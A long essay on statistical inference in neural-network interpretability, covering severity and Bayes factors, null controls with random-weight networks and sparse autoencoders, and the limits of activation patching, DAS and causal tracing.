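By the usual conventions, a Bayes factor of 4.5 is moderate evidence for 153 degrees over 150. If the alternative is 100 degrees, the Bayes factor for every temperature in the table is more than 10⁵⁸⁶. Mayo answers that she would first suspect the thermometer if she saw such an extreme reading. Even if the thermometer is fine, the reading shows that 100 is wrong, not that the temperature has reached 153, since 154 would also fit it better than 100. The plant's managers should certainly act, but they can do so because the water is about 50 degrees too hot, without believing it is above 153.

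This disagreement can change a verdict about a network. Suppose researchers ablate a head and the score drops. The Bayes factor could very strongly favor "the head tracks names" over "the head does nothing", but "the head tracks positions" might predict the drop just as well as "the head tracks names". Van Dongen and colleagues ask for competing hypotheses based on the best available knowledge, which would help here if researchers follow the advice.

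They also want researchers to work out beforehand how often an experiment would mislead. In one of their examples, comparing two groups of 36 people has a 9.6% chance of producing misleading evidence against a real effect. With 190 people per group, the chance falls to 0.2%. Mayo welcomes their interest in severity but finds their position inconsistent. They define evidence as requiring a low chance of being misled, but also say that the severity of a test doesn't change a Bayesian's assessment after the experiment. If the requirement applies only to planning, it can't count against a result from a badly planned experiment.

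### Inflated effects and other complaints

In a small study, only a large observed effect reaches statistical significance, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Severity for a claim about the size of an effect depends on the observed effect, so *Inflated effect sizes and underpowered tests* (Rochefort-Maranda, 2020) concludes that severity is inflated too. In simulations of low-power tests, the average severity for a difference of 0.4 was higher when the true difference was 0.1 than when it was 0.4.

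The same thing can happen when researchers ablate a head on 100 prompts. Suppose the true drop in the score is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.1. The result is significant only if the observed average exceeds 0.196, which happens about 7% of the time, and the mean of those significant averages is 0.24. An observed average of 0.24 gives the claim "the drop exceeds 0.1" a severity of 0.92, although the claim is false.

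In the blog post *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022), Mayo advises estimating the effect with the lower end of a high-confidence interval instead of the observed effect. Here that lower end is about 0.04, just under the true 0.05. In another post, *A statistically significant result indicates H when POW(H) is low* (2022), she denies that low power makes a significant result poor evidence. If a test would seldom reach significance when the drop is only 0.1, reaching it is a better sign that the drop is larger than 0.1. Spanos (2022) also defends severity against Rochefort-Maranda and blames the objection on widespread misconceptions about testing.

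These replies work if readers can see all the results. If journals publish only significant ones, the severity calculation has to account for that filter. If the true drop were 0.1, 48% of significant results would have an average of 0.24 or more, so the severity of "the drop exceeds 0.1" is only 0.52. Under Mayo's principles the filter is part of the method, so 0.52 is the right figure. The objection therefore succeeds against a severity calculation that ignores the filter, but not against severity as Mayo defines it.

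*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) collects reactions to Mayo's 2018 book that the statistician Andrew Gelman invited from other researchers. The psychologist Brian Haig called her approach the most coherent philosophy of statistics available. Wagenmakers, who had not read the book, suggested that it might comfort people as homeopathy does. He added that the only long-term hope for a vague concept like severity was to make it Bayesian, which he and his co-authors attempted three years later.

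Art Owen, another statistician, saw no advantage in severity over an ordinary confidence interval. Corey Yanofsky, a data scientist, noticed that in the examples Mayo works through, severity equals the probability that a Bayesian would calculate from a conventional neutral prior. If the observed average drop is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, for instance, both are 0.84 for the claim that the true drop exceeds 0.1. The two methods agree on simple claims like this one, but Yanofsky found that they can diverge in experiments where researchers look at the data partway through and may stop early, and he thought severity could go badly wrong there.

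Christian Robert complained that the book stays in "Flatland", using models with one or two parameters, and said he had no idea how severity would apply to more complex ones. This is a serious complaint for interpretability, where interesting claims are rarely about a single average. Christian Hennig agreed with the severity requirement in general, but pointed out that error probabilities come from a model of how the data arose, and that no amount of data can rule out every way that model could be wrong.

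### What would researchers repeat?

For neural networks there is a further difficulty:

1. An error probability is the rate at which a method would mislead if researchers repeated it.
2. A trained network has fixed weights and responds identically to identical inputs, so an exact repetition gives the same result every time.
3. Therefore an experiment on a network has no useful error probability until researchers decide what would vary between repetitions.

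Researchers can use statistical tests to study one fixed thing. The sun bends starlight by a fixed amount, and Mayo treats the eclipse expeditions that measured it as an example of statistical testing. Their results varied because of errors in measuring the positions of stars. Researchers can read a network's activations without such errors, so they have to introduce the variation themselves.

Repetitions of the test could vary the prompts, the circuit, the training seed or the analysis. Suppose a circuit, run alone on 100 prompts, reproduces 80% of the whole network's score gap, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The table uses invented figures to show how much the error probability depends on what varies.

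| What varies | Claim | Chance of a result this good if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The circuit reproduces more than 70% of the gap on prompts of this kind | 0.6% |
| Prompts and analyses | The same claim, after researchers try 20 analyses and report the best | Up to 12% |
| Circuits | The circuit is better than a random choice of the same size | 30%, if 30 of 100 random circuits score at least 80% |
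| Training seeds | Most networks from this training process contain such a circuit | 50% |

The last figure is high because the researchers studied only one network. If only half the networks from this process had such a circuit, there would be a 50% chance that the one they picked had it. If they trained five networks with different seeds and found the circuit in all five, the figure would fall to 1 in 32, or about 3%. The number of heads that carry the right name does vary with the seed, as He and colleagues found.

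The right choice depends on the claim. A company releasing one particular model has little reason to care what other seeds would have produced, but a researcher who wants to predict the next model does. The company should care a great deal about which prompts the researchers used, because the role they assign to a component based on one kind of sentence can be too narrow for ordinary text, as it was for head 10.7. If an attacker will choose the prompts, a low error rate on typical ones offers little reassurance.

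Mayo can answer that an error probability describes what a method is capable of, that nobody has to carry out the repetitions, and that researchers can report several error probabilities for several claims. Bayesians also have to choose what to treat as varying, because they need to know how probable a result is under each hypothesis, and for a fixed network that depends on the choice. In the example, the choice moves the error probability from 0.6% to 50%, enough to reverse almost any verdict. A paper that gives a p-value for a circuit without saying what varied omits the information readers need most.

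### Rivals nobody has thought of

Nobody has a list of everything an attention head might do, so "this head tracks names" could be false in ways that nobody has imagined. Nobody can say how probable a result would be under those unimagined explanations, so it seems that nobody can know how severely an experiment has tested a claim about a mechanism.

Mayo's answer is to test smaller claims. "The drop exceeds 0.1" and "the drop is at most 0.1" together cover every possibility, if the statistical model is adequate. She describes the eclipse research this way. Physicists first asked whether starlight bends by more than the 0.87 arcseconds that Newton's theory implied, and then whether the sun's gravity was the cause. They had to rule out a series of explanations that would have saved Newton's theory, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Precise estimates came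 only in the 1960s, from radio observations of quasars, and by then physicists had new rivals to Einstein's theory to test. Mayo concludes that at any stage researchers have severely tested only limited aspects of a theory.

Bayesians have this problem too. In her reply to Howson, Mayo (1997) pointed out that calculating a posterior probability requires prior probabilities for an exhaustive set of hypotheses. That set has to include "something else", and somebody has to say how well it predicts the data. Researchers can avoid this by calculating a Bayes factor for two named hypotheses, but then they learn only which of the two predicted the data better.

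So unconceived rivals are no reason to prefer one school to the other, but they limit what a researcher of either school can claim. She can say that her experiments have ruled out position and repetition as explanations of what the head does, and leave open whether there are other explanations. Specific predictions help, as van Dongen and colleagues would expect. If she predicts that exchanging the names will change the score by between 2.5 and 3, and it does, many rivals would have failed that test, including some nobody has thought of. But a rival that produces the same numbers in a different way would also have passed.

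## Can feature claims pass the usual tests when they are false?

Researchers can test a method without listing every rival explanation of a feature, by running it on a network where they know the feature is absent. If the method finds the feature there too, finding it in a trained network is poor evidence that the feature is there. This kind of test is called a null control, and several widely used methods have done badly on it.

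Saliency maps were an early case. They highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most for a network's prediction, such as the pixels that show a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. A network with random weights can't recognise birds. If its map still outlines the bird, the outline probably comes from edges in the photograph, and it doesn't explain how the trained network recognises anything.

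Testing a claim about a neuron on different data can reveal as much as changing the network. Researchers often decide what a neuron responds to by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and found that a neuron's apparent meaning could change with the dataset the sentences came from. Anyone who used only one dataset would have seen a convincing pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

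### Reading sentiment from a random network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone could produce an apparent effect. The same can happen when researchers report only the best of 144 attention heads.

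Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing, then ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe trained on these averages could tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance, including sentences it had not seen in training.

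The salmon result disappears once researchers correct for the number of tests, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. The probe probably succeeds because a random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, and "wonderful" starts from the same list every time it occurs. The average for a sentence therefore retains some information about its words, and a probe can learn which words go with praise. Sentiment can be read from the random BERT's activations even though the network hasn't learned to represent sentiment, so above-chance accuracy can't distinguish between these two claims.

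Méloux and colleagues propose a test that can:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Make copies of the network with the same architecture and new random weights.
3. Apply the same method to every copy, training a new probe each time.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, add one, and divide by the number of copies plus one.

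The result is a p-value computed over repeated draws of the random weights. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy matches the trained network, the value rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

They applied the test to sentiment, using 1,000 sentences and 20 random copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and they beat the copies by much less than they beat always guessing the most common label.

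In a third experiment, probes used the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The copies kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network) but had random weights in the layers after them. The embeddings alone contained some geographic information. By the final layers, probes did better on the trained model than on the copies, which is evidence that its later layers had also learned something about places.

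The sentiment result shows that beating random guessing, which many probing studies have relied on, was weak evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. Concluding that BERT fails to represent sentiment would repeat Ms Rosy's mistake. A layer had to beat all 20 copies to pass, and the later layers did increasingly well against them.

Researchers can also keep the network the same and change what the probe has to predict. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang give each word an arbitrary label, so "cat" might always be labelled 7. Nothing in the network corresponds to these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. If it does nearly as well on them as on real parts of speech, its success on parts of speech may also come from memorisation.

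### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An SAE can learn tens of thousands of directions, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. In one common test, a language model reads texts with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the direction was active on those tokens. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null control on this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

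In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different embedding each time it occurred. Scores fell almost to chance. The procedure therefore needs some regularity in the activations to give high scores, and a random network provides it by treating the same word in the same way.

The directions from random networks were also simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most of a direction's activity tended to fall on one token or a few. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond to more abstract properties. A description of a simple direction, such as "active on the word 'span'", is easy to write and check, and it can be perfectly accurate.

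Commenters made the same point about the paper's first version in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One noticed that all three features in the paper's sample from random networks responded to single tokens. The thread also quotes a random-weights control from Anthropic's first SAE paper (2023). The researchers found many single-token features, such as "span" and "file", and some others they could not interpret. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

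High scores are therefore good evidence that a description predicts where a direction is active, but poor evidence that the network learned the feature in training, because a direction in a network that has learned nothing can easily score as high.

### Is a random network the wrong comparison?

One reply is that if text already has structure that people find meaningful, a random network may preserve it, and finding it with an SAE is not an error. Heap and colleagues consider this possibility and show how it could happen.

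Let *z* be a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, that records which words or concepts are present. Suppose the network receives *x* = *Dz*, where each column of *D* is the direction for one of them. A layer with random weights *W* then produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The list *z* stays the same and only the directions change, so an SAE trained on the output could find the same concepts as one trained on the input. Real layers also apply non-linear functions, but in toy experiments this did not destroy the structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with fewer active directions than they needed for the original vectors. They leave open whether random networks mostly preserve structure or also add to it.

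The reply works for some claims. "There is a direction for the word 'span' in these activations" may be true of the random network, and if it is, the SAE result is correct. But the reply doesn't support the claim that the trained network learned to represent "span", because a direction that also exists in a random network doesn't require learning.

Chess provides some evidence that comparing trained models with random ones works when the input doesn't already contain the answer. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models. They suggest that language is unusual because each of its concepts, like each of its words, appears rarely. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once), need not be rare.

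A good null control removes the structure the claim is about and keeps as much else as possible, so different claims need different controls.

| Control | What it keeps | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels across sentences | The network and the text | The probe's accuracy is more than chance |
| Give each word an arbitrary label | The identity of words | The probe does more than memorise words |
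| Randomise all the weights | The architecture and the text | Training produced the feature |
| Randomise all layers but keep the embeddings | What the embeddings learned | Later layers learned something more |
| Replace each token with fresh noise | The trained weights | The score depends on regularities in the text |

Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the sentiment probe, because the random BERT's activations do predict sentiment and the probe would have beaten one trained on shuffled labels. A control can also be too strict. Méloux and colleagues mention rotating the activations at random, but an ordinary linear probe can reach the same accuracy with its weights rotated to match. Every claim based on such a probe would fail this control, including true ones.

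### Random autoencoders on a trained network

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. This tests whether an SAE's good scores depend on the directions it has learned.

They began with synthetic data, for which they knew the true features. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together. They then trained SAEs of four designs, all correctly set to learn 3,200 directions with about 20 active at a time. On the more realistic version of the data, in which some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth,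 TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, recovered 43%.

The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the others. Rarity isn't the only problem, because when every feature was equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One found 3 out of 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

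For real activations, they used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and compared four versions of an SAE. The first was trained normally. The second had to keep each direction close to its random starting point. The third kept its directions fixed at random and learned only when to use them. In the fourth, the part that decides when each direction is active stayed random, except for a threshold.

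For probing, researchers pick the single SAE direction that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measure how well it separates them on its own. Guessing scores 0.5. For editing, they change the SAE's activations to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

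| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation pattern fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs, because the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures show that a good score on a single test is weak evidence of good directions. But the comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did that well on all of them. The baseline that matched the trained SAE on editing was clearly behind on probing, where the closest baseline was one that did far worse than the SAE on editing.

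The baseline that did best on editing is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but this leaves considerable room to learn. If a feature *f* is perpendicular to the starting direction *s*, the direction 0.8*s* + 0.6*f* is allowed, and its similarity to *f* is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a direction this constrained has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a direction could be useful without coming that close. The editing score was still 0.68 when they raised the minimum to 0.95, but even then a direction could reach a similarity of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature.

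An edit that changed nothing would still score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would leave every other fact intact. The baseline with directions fixed at random scored 0.55, barely above that, so at this layer the test did distinguish learned directions from random ones. At a later layer of Gemma, and in a layer of the larger Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines scored similarly there, but this means little because hardly any of the edits worked.

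Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and baselines. The trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of no difference.

They suggest that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact, since its frozen versions also scored well on real activations. This doesn't follow from their results. If the standard measures can't distinguish SAEs that recover the right features from those that don't, the frozen versions' scores can't show that TopK failed to recover them on real data.

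### Would a perfect autoencoder pass?

Researchers need a null control to find out whether a bad SAE can pass a test, and a positive control to find out whether a good one would. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used synthetic data to audit SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and added an artificial one built directly from the true features.

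One test in the set measures how well an SAE can remove a false association, for example between gender and profession, from a probe. With its usual settings, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With other settings, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse. On another test, SAEs scored lower the longer they had been trained on real activations. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. Neither a high nor a low score on such a test is good evidence of an SAE's quality.

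Probing did better than this on most tasks, ranking the synthetic SAEs in roughly the right order, and its correlation with how well they matched the true features reached 0.87. But when the task was to detect a single feature, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate at the usual setting, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This helps to reconcile Chanin's results with those of Korznikov and colleagues, because probing can rank trained SAEs sensibly and still give a high score to one with random directions.

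### Do the same features come back?

If an SAE's directions belong to the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should recover them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as recovered if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were recovered in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were recovered in at most 5% of them.

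They then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of its features could still score highly, but the share of features that reliably recurred fell sharply. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than description scores that a feature depends on what the network learned. However, all 96 SAEs were trained on the same activations in the same order, so a feature peculiar to that text could also recur every time.

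The features that did not recur mattered less to the network's predictions. Because they were active less often than the stable features, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them, and this still harmed the predictions much less than removing stable features did. Descriptions of the features that did not recur more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

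But a feature that doesn't recur across runs can still be real. The unstable directions from different runs differed individually but lay in much the same region of the activation space. In a synthetic example, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 true features in a single plane and let 80 others point anywhere. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but the real features within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time because the method couldn't consistently identify their directions.

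Recurrence also depends on the SAE design. An older design had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar number of active directions. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used the same similarity threshold on other language models and found that fewer than 4% of features had a unique match in a second run. Stricter matching is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs. Researchers who claim that a feature is stable should therefore report the SAE design, the model and the matching rule.

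Changing the size of the SAE can change the features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues argue from this that the directions an SAE finds are not the network's basic units. A small SAE might have one direction for punctuation where a larger one has separate directions for commas, full stops and question marks. Both descriptions could be accurate without showing whether the network treats punctuation as one thing or as three.

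### A weak test and a real feature

The results from random networks and random SAEs don't show that claims about SAE features are false. Suppose that 70 of 100 directions from random networks have descriptions that score at least 0.9, and a direction from a trained network scores exactly 0.9. The claim that training produced this feature has a severity of only 0.3, because a direction from a random network would score at least as high 70% of the time. But features that training did produce would often score 0.9 too, so the score isn't evidence against the claim. Heap and colleagues accordingly don't claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what random networks contain, and Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluations rather than SAEs themselves.

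Other results suggest that trained networks do contain structure that random ones lack. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs trained in the same way on a small language model and on a random copy of it. By one measure of how unevenly the directions are arranged, the SAEs differed at all ten layers examined, though the comparison covers only one pair of models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in the network's activations, without an SAE. The same search on randomly initialised models found none of 175 features in two models and 11 in a third. A method with so few false discoveries gives much better evidence for each feature it finds in a trained model, at least against the explanation that any network of that architecture would show it.

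Researchers also disagree about a separate question, whether SAEs are useful. Chanin cites studies in which simpler methods did better, including ordinary probes for classifying text and prompting for steering a model. But the title of a later paper states that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" at steering. Neither side's results settle which features are real, because a network could contain a feature that doesn't help with any of these tasks, and an arbitrary direction could help.

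Researchers can make a comparison with a random SAE more demanding by deciding in advance what would count as failure. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) said it would keep the claim in its title if SAE features, weighted by rarity, significantly outperformed a random set of the same size in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the two were too close to separate in 8 or more, the researchers would credit the rarity weighting instead. For a fair comparison, the random set had to be about as sparse as the SAE. It matched the SAE's average number of active features, about 125, but its median was only 50, so the two differed in how that number was distributed as well as in what they had learned.

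However, averages over thousands of directions can't show what a particular direction tracks. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs, one of which had a direction described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". That direction might instead respond to a few words, such as "kind". Researchers could test this with "a kind of cheese", which has the word without the meaning, and "she gave her coat to a stranger", which has the meaning without the word. If the direction were active only for the second phrase, that would be evidence against the word-based explanation. They would need many such pairs, chosen before they looked at the results, and would also need to run them on a random network. Even then, they would have shown only that the direction tracks kindness. They would have to intervene on the direction to find out whether the network uses it.

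## Does intervening on a network show which mechanism it uses?

A probe that reads sentiment from a network's activations shows only that the activations correlate with sentiment. A barometer's needle also correlates with the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. If researchers change the activations and the output changes as the claim predicts, the activations help cause the output.

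Networks suit intervention experiments unusually well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers know every connection in a network, can set any internal value they like and can read all the others at the same time. In a medical study, a hidden difference between patients might explain why the treated ones did better. When a researcher runs a network twice on the same input and overwrites one activation in the second run, only the overwriting can explain a change in the output.

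But researchers usually also want to conclude that the network ordinarily produces its output through the activation they overwrote. To conclude this, they have to assume that the altered network works the same way as the unaltered one.

### A patch that opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this assumption can fail when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. To do this, researchers measure how far the activations for two inputs extend along the direction, then shift one set until it extends as far as the other. If **h** and **h′** are the two sets of activations and **v** is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

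**h** + (**v**·**h′** − **v**·**h**) **v**

A toy network adapted from their paper has one input *x*, three hidden values and one output:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = *x*, *h*₃ = 0, output = *h*₁ + 2*h*₃

The output always equals *x*. It gets there through *h*₁, because nothing reads *h*₂ and *h*₃ is 0 for every input. Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction **v** = (0, 1, 1)/√2 carries the input, and patches along it from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1:

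1. The activations are (1, 1, 0) for the first input and (5, 5, 0) for the second.
2. Along **v**, they measure 1/√2 and 5/√2, so she has to add 4/√2 times **v**, or (0, 2, 2).
3. The patched activations are (1, 3, 2).
4. The output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

For any inputs *x* and *x′*, the patched activations are (*x*, (*x* + *x′*)/2, (*x′* − *x*)/2) and the output is *x′*. This is exactly how the network would behave if **v** carried the input, but on ordinary inputs the output depends only on *h*₁. The patch reads *x′* from *h*₂, which the network never uses, and changes the output through *h*₃, which is inactive on ordinary inputs.

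Other patches reveal the mistake. Patching *h*₂ alone doesn't change the output because nothing downstream uses it, and patching *h*₃ alone doesn't change the output because *h*₃ is 0 in both runs. If the researcher replaces both completely, the activations are (1, 5, 0) and the output is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal, and the Name Mover Heads read it. Makelov and colleagues looked for it in the MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that transforms the list of numbers at each position separately. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The MLP computes 3,072 internal values but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions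 of its internal activity, like *h*₂, affect nothing later.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction. DAS adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They did this for the MLP and for the main list of numbers at "to" after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the score gap between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the patch.

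| What they patched | Reduction in score gap | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole list at "to" | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in that list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the Name Mover Heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

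Patching the direction in the MLP substantially reduced the score gap, but patching the whole MLP slightly widened it. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the direction was tested on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the DAS training data. In a null control, a direction was trained on an MLP with random weights, and the change it produced was added to the real MLP's output. This reduced the score gap even more than the original direction had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch is poor evidence that the real MLP has learned anything about them.

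The direction in the main list did much better. Everything that earlier layers have computed at "to" passes through this list, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. DAS can therefore find either a direction the network uses or one it doesn't, and changing the output doesn't show which it has found.

### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the result in the MLP an interpretability illusion. Several developers of DAS object to that label. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard such directions as real features of how a network spreads information over many units.

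The toy network gives them some support. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction there between used and unused directions is artificial, because it depends on the choice of axes. If **v** is one of the axes and the other two are (−2, −1, 1)/√6 and (1, −1, 1)/√3, the input travels along **v**, the second axis has no effect on the output, and the third is always 0. These axes describe the same network equally well. But in a real model, a similar change of axes would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the attention heads before it. Makelov and colleagues think this would give a worse explanation, because heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs.

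Wu and colleagues also argue that keeping only the readable part of a direction is a bad test, because it rejects directions that both sides accept. The direction (1, 0, 0) follows *h*₁, the unit that carries the input. Its readable part is (0.2, 0, 0.4), and they calculate that a patch along this from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. But they left the shortened direction at a length of about 0.45. They say that rescaling it to length 1 would weaken the effect further, but it actually brings the output to 5. After rescaling, the illusory direction also passes, since its readable part points the same way. The toy network has one output and therefore only one readable direction, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones there. In GPT-2's MLP, the readable part can vary over as many as 768 dimensions, so the test is more informative.

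Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are more persuasive. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything, since they often reach about 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the score gap, because several components contribute to the prediction and changing one alone will seldom change it. A fall of 46.7% from the usual gap of about 3.5 would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33 to 1 to 6 to 1. That is a real effect, but a researcher who required most predictions to change would have rejected the direction in the MLP and kept the one in the main list.

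Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on any other pair. They would instead train on many facts and test on new ones.

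The two sides agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they changed about 4% of predictions through the MLP and about 70% through the main list. Patching this direction in the MLP can shift the answer, but the claim that GPT-2 uses the MLP to track the order of the names has much weaker support, since a random MLP passed the same test. The claim could still be true if the MLP contained two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part.

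### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers sometimes support a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing that place and checking whether the model's answer changes. ROME, a widely used editing method, alters the weights of one MLP. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared its success with the results of causal tracing, a method for locating facts. Tracing works as follows:

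1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". In their example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Record how much of the lost probability returns. If most of it does, those layers carried information about the answer.

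"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall correctly, then edited them at different layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where the editing method ROME makes its edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

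ROME leaves little variation to explain, because its average score was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. It helped most with an artificial task in which the edited model had to answer the same noisy prompt that tracing uses.

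If an edit works in almost any layer, its success in one layer is very weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Makelov and colleagues suggest how this can happen. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read, the effect almost disappeared. So an edit can work by activating an unused path, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

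None of this refutes causal tracing. Hase and colleagues think that tracing identifies where a model carries a fact, while editing tests where a change can override it. They studied only two models and short English prompts, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

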